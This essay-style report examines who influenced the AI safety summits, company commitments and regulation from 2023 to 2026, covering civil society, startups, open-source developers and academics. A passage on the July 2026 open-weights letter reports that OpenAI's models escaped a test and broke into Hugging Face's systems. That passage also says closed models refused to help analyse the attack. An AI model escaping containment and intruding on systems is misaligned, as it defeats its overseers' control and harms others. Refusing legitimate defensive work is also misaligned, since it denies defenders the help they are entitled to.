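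The summit's dates also shut some people out. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley, pointed out that the dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in the last slot of the last day, in what Brookings called "a far-off room".

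The companies made their promises on 19 February, the day civil society was absent. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at the opening ceremony, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have two parts. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* explains that one part commits the companies to helping produce evidence about how people really use AI, to support policymaking. The other commits them to improving how they test AI systems across languages and cultures.

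The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the participating firms, which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Indian companies such as Sarvam AI and Soket. The Indian firms are much smaller than the leading labs, so the range of signatories did widen. It is again unclear who wrote the text. Fortune (2026) described the commitments as announced by the Indian government and endorsed by the companies, but either could have written them.

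These promises may do some good. A model that is safe in English can behave badly in Tamil, and governments need to know how people use AI before they can plan for its effects on jobs. But the promises commit the companies to less than the one in Seoul to hold back a dangerous model. Time noted that they did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI's risks.

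The exclusion of civil society is not to blame for this. The White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and the largest companies in the talks were American. Campaigners would have faced the same obstacle even with full access to every session.

### Where the drafting happened

Attendance rose from about 150 people at Bletchley to several hundred thousand at New Delhi. None of the published accounts identifies a clause in a company commitment that a union, a campaign group or an academic drafted. The evidence suggests that negotiators had always done most of the drafting before the guests arrived, not that the hosts moved it elsewhere as they admitted more people.

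Kak learned of the testing promises when they were announced. The Seoul commitments were published on the summit's opening day, and two of the signatories were not on the list of participants. In New Delhi, the minister read out his commitments at the opening ceremony. A text that is ready when a summit opens must have been worked out in the weeks before, in calls and emails between officials and companies, so inviting more people to the summit could not have changed it.

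The larger summits also changed whom critics could confront. Kak told executives directly that their companies had too much power. In New Delhi far more campaigners spoke, but the organisers kept them away on the day the executives came. Bletchley's three places were probably more useful for embarrassing a company or persuading a minister than hundreds of places on panels with no executives or ministers listening. Tennison takes roughly the same view, although she had more reason than most to resent Bletchley.

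The Indian approach has a fair defence. Hundreds of thousands of people can't edit a document together, and a summit that lets students and small firms see the technology serves a purpose that Bletchley ignored. Heads of state also need security, which makes open admission hard to manage on the day they speak. But security doesn't explain why a few dozen accredited researchers could not attend when executives could.

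Hickok and colleagues propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of holding parallel events. They also observe that the summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host invents its own procedure, often late, and Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit. Companies with large policy staffs can cope with this because officials will contact them anyway, but a small charity has to find out whom to write to, and a draft may already exist by the time it does.

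## Startups and open-source developers

Startup founders and open-source programmers complained about the agreements of 2023 nearly as loudly as unions and rights groups did. The term "smaller developers" covers startups and non-profit groups that build or adapt AI models without the budgets of the leading labs. Many said that nobody had invited them to the talks, and many also said that their largest competitors were helping to write rules that would bind everyone. These complaints are separate, because a government could invite fifty founders to a summit and still adopt the rules that OpenAI prefers, or meet only OpenAI and still exempt every small firm in the country.

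### Absent from Bletchley

Almost four months before the Bletchley summit, Christopher Brennan, co-founder of the AI startup Overtone, asked Rishi Sunak to invite startups to it. In *If Sunak wants the UK to lead on AI* (2023), he wrote that Sunak's meeting with the heads of three leading labs was not enough. Brennan wanted tiered rules, with stricter duties for AI that could cause harm at scale. He argued that officials could not set the tiers sensibly unless small firms were there to explain how new rules would affect their work.

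By October, Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for Sunak, had announced that there would be about 100 guests and that the companies invited would be those building the most powerful models. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the European venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that officials could not help the industry properly without hearing from startups. Victor Botev, co-founder of the Oslo startup Iris.ai, said that smaller firms and open-source developers often pioneer new ideas, "yet their voices on regulation go unheard", according to The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023). UKTN's *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* criticised the government for not having published a guest list with little over a week to go.

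The guest list turned out better for them than they had feared. It included 16 startups and scaleups by UKTN's count, and several developers of open-weight models, among them EleutherAI, Mistral AI and Meta. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, publicly supported the summit. Botev was wrong if he meant that no open-model developer would be heard. But Mistral and EleutherAI train their own large models, whereas Brennan was speaking for teams of three or four people who adapt models released by others. The guest list was built around the most powerful models, so it excluded these teams by design.

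Almasque would probably have been unhappy with this summit even with an invitation, because she wanted one about something else. She told The Next Web that worrying about long-term risks before building a healthy industry was like a startup worrying about "its IPO price before it's raised seed funding". She wanted larger research budgets, public investment funds and help in attracting talent to startups, none of which has much to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities.

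Clifford replied to such critics on X. "There is no more vocal champion for startups than me!" he wrote, but he argued that a summit on frontier risk should invite the companies that create the risk. In response to the charge that large firms were shutting out newcomers, he said he was trying to achieve the opposite. According to Tech Monitor, he said that companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny and that "companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate".

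This is a good answer to anyone who fears new burdens. If the only result of a meeting is that Google must let officials test its models, a ten-person firm loses little by not attending. The Bletchley testing agreement also matched Clifford's promise, since it named ten company entries and placed no duty on anyone else.

It is a weaker answer to Brennan, who also wanted tiers. Somebody has to decide where the frontier ends, and the firms just below the line have the most to lose from a careless decision. Many startups are also customers of the leading labs, so a rule that binds only the labs can still hurt startups. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Any startup whose product ran on those models would have had to find another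 supplier quickly.

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announced its commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. It defined frontier models as large, versatile models that are more capable than the best existing ones.

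Read literally, the rule is almost impossible to satisfy. A company had to deploy a model better than every existing one, but once deployed, that model would itself be an existing one. The founders presumably meant companies that were likely to set the next record, and the founders would decide which companies those were. A startup that matched GPT-4 at a tenth of the price would not have qualified, nor would a non-profit group that published improved versions of other people's models. The British government's definition of frontier AI was a little wider, because it included models that matched the best.

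As a private group, the Forum could choose its members, and it had reason to stay small if they were going to share information about how to misuse their products. But it also planned to identify best practices for the industry and contribute to government initiatives, including one run by the G7 group of rich democracies. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". A small firm might first encounter a practice agreed in the Forum as an official standard, when it would be hard to change.

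The founders promised a public library of safety tests, which would be most useful to developers who can't afford to design their own. They also said they would consult civil society and governments within weeks about the Forum's design, but did not mention consulting smaller companies.

The Forum later relaxed the definition and became more explicit about funding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must help to fund the Forum for at least three years. That page lists six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. Meta was then the best-known large company releasing open-weight models. The rule therefore excluded small developers of every kind, but not large companies that released their models openly.

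### Two letters about openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, and gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories conceded that criminals can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary models and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control could protect society. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

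They asked for investment in openness to support independent research, help regulators and the public scrutinise large systems, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. They did not ask for a seat at Bletchley, an exemption from any rule or a change to any draft. They also admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release open models.

The list of signatories was broad, which explains the lack of detail. It included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Amba Kak, Alexandra Reeve Givens and Joy Buolamwini, who wanted stronger laws against harmful AI, also signed, as did serving ministers from France and Taiwan, Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two senior scientists at Meta. Many of the signatories were not outsiders. Kak, Yann LeCun, Alondra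 Nelson and Marietje Schaake attended the summit that opened the next day.

On 3 November, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a letter to President Biden about the executive order he had signed four days earlier. The signatories included Mensch, LeCun, Amjad Masad of the software startup Replit and Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify. Lütke had already written that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", according to the Press Herald.

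The letter's signatories objected mainly to the order's term "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general model that could be turned to dangerous ends. Le explains in *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* that they found the term so broad and vague that it could impose heavy reporting duties on small companies, which rarely have staff dedicated to regulation. The signatories invited the administration to discuss rules that would let open-source AI flourish. They also claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can explain. Martin Casado, the partner at the firm who had promoted the letter, later conceded that this claim was false.

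Casado said the leading companies did not speak for most of the people who had helped build the industry. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warned governments against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". He also thought the debate had included too few smaller companies.

### Did the large companies write the order?

Several critics of the executive order said that incumbents had shaped it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that the leading companies had supplied the input through their lobbyists and White House contacts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* said more cautiously that incumbents had provided part of the input, and that newer firms that were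 not consulted would face a much higher barrier to entry. The administration had also held listening sessions with academics, unions and rights groups, so Le exaggerated in writing that it had met exclusively with leaders of large technology companies.

The content of the order is evidence against the stronger accusations, that the largest companies wrote it to suit themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft had both supported licences for powerful AI systems. A licensing requirement is the rule most likely to shut out small rivals, because a firm without a licence may not operate. But the order contained no such requirement, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani pointed out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. This evidence is not conclusive, because a president would probably need Congress to create a licensing system.

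Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview with Axios. But he partly blamed his own side, saying "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first ...". Sam Altman, by contrast, had testified to Congress in May 2023 and met dozens of lawmakers. Horowitz's firm got him into the White House after the order, so it could surely have tried before. Most startups could not have done the same, and Press Herald reported Casado's view that their founders were too busy with their companies to lobby anyone.

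### What 10^26 operations cost

The order's reporting rule allows a direct test of whether the large companies' influence burdened small ones. The order required the commerce secretary to define which models the rule would cover (Federal Register, 2023). Until then, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications).

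Reaching that threshold would have cost about $140 million in chip rental, if each chip cost $2 an hour. A leading AI chip of the time could perform about 10^15 operations a second at best. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that each achieves 40% of its maximum, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 70 million hours. To finish in three months, a company would need roughly 32,000 chips running continuously.

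The assumptions are rough, but the conclusion does not depend on them. The cost would be $70 million at $1 an hour and $280 million at $4. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

| Training operations | Which rule uses the threshold | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The 2023 order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 70,000 | $140,000 |
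| 10^25 | The European Union's AI Act, for models that may pose "systemic risks" | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | The 2023 order, for all other models | 70 million | $140 million |

The general threshold therefore affected no ordinary startup. Narayanan and colleagues noted that every open model released by then fell well below it. Any company that did cross it had to tell the government about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. The cost of this reporting would be small for a firm that can spend $140 million on computing. A second rule covered owners of very large computing clusters, but a cluster needed about 100,000 chips in one data centre to qualify, assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip.

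The Andreessen Horowitz letter objected to the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which was much wider than the reporting threshold. According to Hardcore Software, the definition referred to models with "tens of billions of parameters", a size that open models had already reached. The threshold, which appeared several pages later, determined who had to report. The definition alone required no paperwork from small firms, though a reader who stopped there had reason to be alarmed.

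The reporting rule covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes or proteins, from 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. A training run of that size costs about $140,000, which a young biotechnology company or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The threshold was lower for security reasons, since a specialised model might help someone design a pathogen well before it had general abilities such as conversation. This was the only part of the rule that could plausibly burden a small firm, but the published complaints concentrated on general models.

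Sinofsky objected to the principle. He imagined a government in the 1970s limiting the speed of microprocessors in case they became dangerous. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* presents this as a core argument against the order and describes the threshold as a limit on the development of new models. However, the order did not stop anyone from training a larger model. A fairer analogy would be a rule requiring anyone who built an exceptionally fast processor to tell the government, which would be a much smaller burden.

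### Fears about later thresholds

Smaller developers had a better case for worrying about later changes to the rules. Under the order, the commerce secretary could update the technical conditions regularly, without a vote in Congress. If the secretary had lowered the threshold to the European figure of 10^25, training a model that met it would have cost $14 million, which some startups can raise. Narayanan and colleagues thought the order was good for openness on balance, but warned that the threshold might change and that the register of large models might lead to licensing.

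A threshold can also cover more firms without changing. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a training run of a given size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations in an undated count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold chosen to single out a handful of very large companies will not do so for long, but the forecast does not show how many startups will be affected, because many of those models may come from companies that are already large.

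In a letter released by his office, Senator Mark Warner encouraged companies that had signed the July 2023 commitments to extend every promise to their less capable models. He also complained that the companies did not seem inclined to apply the promises to models they had released as open source. Warner was writing to large companies about voluntary promises, so no startup had to do anything. But his reasoning, that less capable models cause trouble because so many people use them, would apply equally to a popular model from a small firm.

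The government did consult outsiders before deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. The order told the Commerce Department to publicly consult companies, academics and civil society on models whose weights are widely available, and to report to the president within 270 days. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting such models, but recommended keeping the option open for future ones. Open-source developers could hardly have expected a better result, and they got it through an open process, which the July 2023 commitments had lacked.

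In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned witnesses from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face about open models and held round tables with small firms, as Holyrood reported. In its report, the committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and said the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee can only advise ministers, but the small firms had at least persuaded one official body that their fear was reasonable.

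President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters noted, so nobody will know whether a later secretary would have lowered the threshold. By then the argument had moved to the states. In August 2024 a16z (2024) wrote to the sponsor of a California safety bill that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Less than a year after Horowitz blamed his side for its absence, his firm was exchanging letters with legislators about the wording of bills.

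### Who spoke for the small

Andreessen Horowitz is an awkward advocate for those left out. It was an early investor in Facebook, and Sinofsky, one of the order's fiercest critics, was a board partner there. Casado called the engineers and entrepreneurs who stayed out of the debate a "silent majority", but he could not know that people who had not given their views agreed with him.

None of this refutes the argument. A venture capital firm earns money when its startups grow, so it shares their interests on many questions. Who paid for the letter also has no bearing on whether a rule would crush small competitors. But the investor's size does weaken the complaint that startups were left out, because a firm with access to lawmakers is poor evidence that startups have none.

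The larger problem is that smaller developers do not all want the same thing. Narayanan and colleagues report that a coalition including EleutherAI and Hugging Face argued, in a position paper on a draft of the European AI Act, that legal duties should fall on those who use AI models rather than on those who publish them for free. This would protect a volunteer who releases a model, but it would also leave a three-person startup responsible for whatever that model does inside its product. The startup might well prefer to buy from a large company that accepts some of the liability. One representative for "startups and open source" could not have represented both.

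Large companies had supported openness from the start. In July 2023 Meta (2023) published a statement supporting its own open approach to AI, which Tan and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz signed. In November 2024 the leaders of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz jointly published *AI for Startups* (2024). Both firms said they believed in open-source AI, which Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* called surprising given Microsoft's close ties to OpenAI. A year earlier, critics had named Microsoft as one of the firms trying to keep newcomers out.

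### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research. Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

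The original signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Replit, which had all featured in the disputes of 2023, as well as Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Palantir. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and EleutherAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Of the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, only Anthropic had not signed.

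The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked policymakers to:

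- expand access to computing for startups and researchers;
- invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools;
- avoid premature restrictions on open models;
- distinguish unlawful copying from ordinary distillation, in which developers use one model's outputs to train another.

The letter does not mention China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it. Its signatories also did not ask for a place in any talks. The signatories of 2023 had invited Biden to a discussion, but companies like Microsoft and Nvidia don't need to ask for one.

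An incident that month supported their argument about defence. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a virus while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable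 models entirely, such as those from startups and universities.

That is close to what Clifford had offered in 2023, with scrutiny for the powerful and freedom for the rest. Open-source developers had less reason to find this reassuring in 2026. In 2023 every open model was far below the threshold, so a rule for frontier models would not have applied to them. By mid-2026 the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. An exemption for weak models therefore no longer protects open models as a group, though it still protects small startups.

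The wording of a rule can make this worse. A developer can test an open model before release just as it would a closed one. But if a law also requires the developer to watermark everything the model produces, or to prevent certain uses, the publisher of an open model can't comply, as Narayanan and colleagues explained in 2023. Such a law would make open release impossible even though it applied to every company equally. Drafters would need to know this, so they have good reason to show the draft to people who publish open models.

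Axios saw the 2026 dispute over open weights as a division by business model, which describes it better than "small against large" does. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that needs them, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they control. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". The request for more computing for startups also suits Amazon and Microsoft, which rent it out.

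Business interests do not fully explain who signed. OpenAI and Google signed despite selling mostly closed models. Both also release some open models, and Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared a government that dictates which models companies may offer. Meta, still the company most associated with openness, launched its first closed model in April 2026. Mistral also signed, although a ban on Moonshot, its Chinese rival in open-weight models, might have won it customers.

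A company's size still matters to the other complaint, that smaller firms were absent. A small lab that has not seen the testing framework the White House agreed with AI companies in 2026 cannot check whether it is exempt.

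## Academics: which experts were heard, and in what role

Academics were the best represented outsiders at Bletchley, with 24 of the 120 entries on the guest list. Matt Clifford had said he expected them to be one of the main groups, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Yet the organisers of a rival "People's Summit" publicised an analysis accusing the government of "sidelining the UK's academic prowess in the field of AI", in The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023). This accusation is hard to reconcile with the guest list, which included the Royal Society, the British Academy and three entries from Oxford, although Cambridge was missing.

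But the list names only institutions. The University of Birmingham was on it, yet Mark Lee, a professor there, called the summit a "photo opportunity". He wanted people with legal and ethical knowledge in the discussion as well as the companies, according to EM360Tech's *Why the UK's AI Safety Summit Failed Before it Started*.

### Which disciplines were invited

Many of the critics at Oxford worked in the humanities and social sciences. In the university's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that serious researchers had studied AI ethics for years and that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress". John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, wanted democratic participation instead of a process run by "technocratic elites". Lulu Shi of the education department complained that nobody had put social justice at the centre of the discussion. The summit's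 supporters in the same collection included Jared Tanner, a mathematician, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who teaches public management.

Alongside scientists, the government invited Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Some of the critics were technical experts. Neil Lawrence, who signed the open letter to Sunak, is a professor of machine learning. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded an AI company, added his name after the letter came out.

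Martin attended the first day, and his account for the Blavatnik School of Government, *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, suggests a better explanation. He describes a polite but fundamental disagreement about what the problem was. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had argued before the summit that AI could lead to human extinction. Yann LeCun of Meta thought the dangers were fairly mild. Martin saw a series of separate and manageable problems, from disinformation to cyberattacks. Russell and LeCun are both computer scientists, so a government could invite academics from only one discipline and still get opposite advice.

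Some academics thought the summit did too little about extreme risks. Fortune noted that several of the Chinese academics who attended had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than those in the Bletchley Declaration. An expert's discipline therefore mattered less than whether their subject was on the agenda, which the government had already set.

Schaake, who chaired the round table on AI's effects on society, had one of the best positions of any critic. She still told Scientific American that policymaking should be "independent and not an opportunity for capture by companies". Two days before the summit, she had urged governments to hear from a wider range of experts and from people already affected by AI. Being invited evidently did not satisfy her. She had a say in the summary of a discussion but not in the companies' promises.

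Choosing experts from more disciplines would not have guaranteed better advice. Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, incorrectly wrote that the British and American governments were requiring official approval before companies could release products. Biden's order only made some developers report their test results, and the British agreement on testing was voluntary.

### Advice before the summit

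Lawrence had tried to influence the agenda while he was still a government adviser. On 6 June 2023 he wrote to the technology secretary, Chloe Smith. He supported the government's plan to let existing regulators deal with AI, pointed to practical measures already under way, such as the Online Safety Bill, and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023).

That month the government announced a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. The government kept the regulatory policy Lawrence liked. But although he was an official adviser, he had no more control over the summit's subject than the campaigners with whom he later signed the letter.

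Social scientists had their turn on 12 October, when the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a private round table with officials from the technology department. It was one of the four official events before the summit, according to the British Academy. Its summary, the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), records what the participants wanted officials to consider:

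- present and medium-term risks as well as distant ones, because a focus on speculation could make the public doubt that anyone was dealing with harms already happening;
- different rules for different uses of AI, and ways for regulators to see data on how people use it;
- the danger of monopolies, since only certain companies could afford to train large language models;
- copyright and licensing in the creative industries;
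- money and time for social scientists to track unexpected effects of AI as they emerge;
- regular public engagement, to avoid repeating the backlash against genetically modified crops.

Some of this was very practical. For example, officials writing an agreement with the companies could have asked them for usage data. However, the published summary does not mention the companies' promises or a draft of the declaration, and it names none of the participants. The government had published the summit's objectives on 4 September, more than five weeks before the round table. It invited the social scientists as part of its "wider engagement", mainly to discuss issues outside the summit's scope.

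*AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes a similar event at the Royal Society a week before the summit. Gina Neff, who studies the effects of digital technology on workers, joined senior scientists and Britain's AI minister, Viscount Camrose, to imagine the risks that AI could pose to science. The minister thus met an expert on work shortly before a summit without unions, but the event was about science rather than work.

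These discussions may have influenced the Bletchley round table on the role of scientists, which, according to the UK government, asked for research using "multiple methodologies, including social science". In a statement published by the Royal Academy of Engineering after the summit, Britain's four national academies welcomed the progress but insisted that AI was "not solely a technical matter" and that the public should be involved from the outset.

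### A report without recommendations

Academics gained their most lasting role on the summit's second day. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) set out narrow terms. Bengio's team would summarise existing research without producing new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, unlike the independent academics who later chaired the drafting of a European code. British officials would provide the secretariat, and a panel of experts representing governments would advise.

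The ban on recommendations made sense because governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same description of a danger. Both China and the United States supported the project in 2023. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, compared the project to the UN's climate science panel and hoped it would work faster. The drawback is that Bengio's team can report that a safeguard often fails but can't recommend requiring companies to replace it.

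An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. That edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as the extreme risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped those four subjects from the second edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, though they kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio said that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, were covering the wider effects.

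Critics had wanted several of the dropped subjects on the Bletchley agenda. The UN panel has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions, according to Tech Policy Press. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Academics who study discrimination or privacy therefore still have an official channel, but it is separate from the one Bletchley created.

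The report involved a wider range of people as its subject narrowed. Schaake, Nelson and the economist Daron Acemoglu were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Thirty organisations listed as civil society and 18 from industry commented on a draft, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, Anthropic and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. Neither list included a trade union, although the report had a chapter on jobs.

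This is much closer to a drafting role than anything civil society had in the company commitments of 2023. Critics and companies read the same draft, and both could ask for changes. But the text places no duties on anyone, which probably made it easier to share.

It is hard to find a company commitment that resulted from the Report's evidence. The Seoul commitments came just after the interim version, but companies had begun publishing safety policies before Bletchley, and part of the Seoul text came from the White House promises of July 2023. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but 16 companies had already promised such frameworks at Seoul, so the Report was mostly recording an existing commitment.

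Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced the New Delhi commitments, had written a foreword to the 2026 edition of the Report. It highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company must add safeguards if its model reaches a certain level of danger. The New Delhi commitments were about data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. Both would help fill gaps in the evidence, so the Report may have had some influence. But the companies did not take on the stricter measures Vaishnaw had highlighted.

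Bengio did not expect the Report to be enough on its own. In *Yoshua Bengio*, published by Transformer, he said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The 2026 edition does not list the United States, home to most of the leading labs, among the countries represented on its advisory panel.

Academics outside the official process could be blunter, though companies did not have to answer them. Fifteen academics, led from Cambridge, reviewed the safety policies that companies had released before Bletchley. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* mentions their review when reporting that experts thought the companies' commitments were far from sufficient.

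### Company money and computing power

In a statement published by CDT, the civil society participants at Bletchley called for research that informs policy to have "unambiguous independence from industry influence". Inviting more academics does less to balance the companies' influence if the academics depend on the companies too.

The best-known evidence, now several years old, is *The Grey Hoodie Project*, for which Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. When they also counted jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the figure was 125 of 148 (84%). Among the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 had received direct funding and 32 had a tie of some kind.

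Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify the other 118 professors, so the true share with direct funding was between 29% and 73%. The apparently higher rate among ethics researchers (58%) is based on so few people that two fewer grants would have erased the difference. Abdalla and Abdalla also warned against generalising from the four universities, which are among the richest and best connected.

Two newer studies count papers instead of people.

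| Study | Sample | What counts as a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors with known funding, four universities | A company grant or award at any time | 52% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Company funding recorded for the paper | 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 papers on language processing, 2000–2024 | At least one author affiliated with a company | 28% overall, over a third in 2024 |

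The results differ so much partly because a single grant is enough to count a professor as funded for a whole career, but it may pay for only a few papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, also found that public and non-profit bodies had funded 51% of the papers, about five times the companies' share. They treat their figures as a minimum, since authors do not always acknowledge their funders. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that about nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had authors from elsewhere.

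None of these studies measures whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict of interest does not mean acting on it, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies intended to influence anybody. The positions taken by people in this dispute are a reason not to assume that the companies influenced them. Lawrence's chair at Cambridge is named after DeepMind, but he signed a letter against the dominance of large technology companies. Bengio co-founded Element AI, one of the 14 companies that Abdalla and Abdalla counted as Big Tech, and he now presses governments to act.

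But the worry is reasonable. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of nutrition research in which work fully funded by industry was about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as work with no industry funding. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google itself has questioned a campaign group's research on the grounds that a rival, Oracle, had paid for it. Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask, without making any answer false. A professor who expects a company to pay for research on making models fairer, but not for research on whether to build them, may never propose the latter.

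Disclosing business ties would help readers to judge experts' views, but such disclosure is often missing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a well-known article that called for AI policy based on science but did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and the founders of several AI companies. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest requiring researchers to state their interests when they submit a paper. Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and cut most ties between academics and the industry. If the British government had applied that rule strictly to past ties, it could have invited only one of the 33 ethics researchers they studied.

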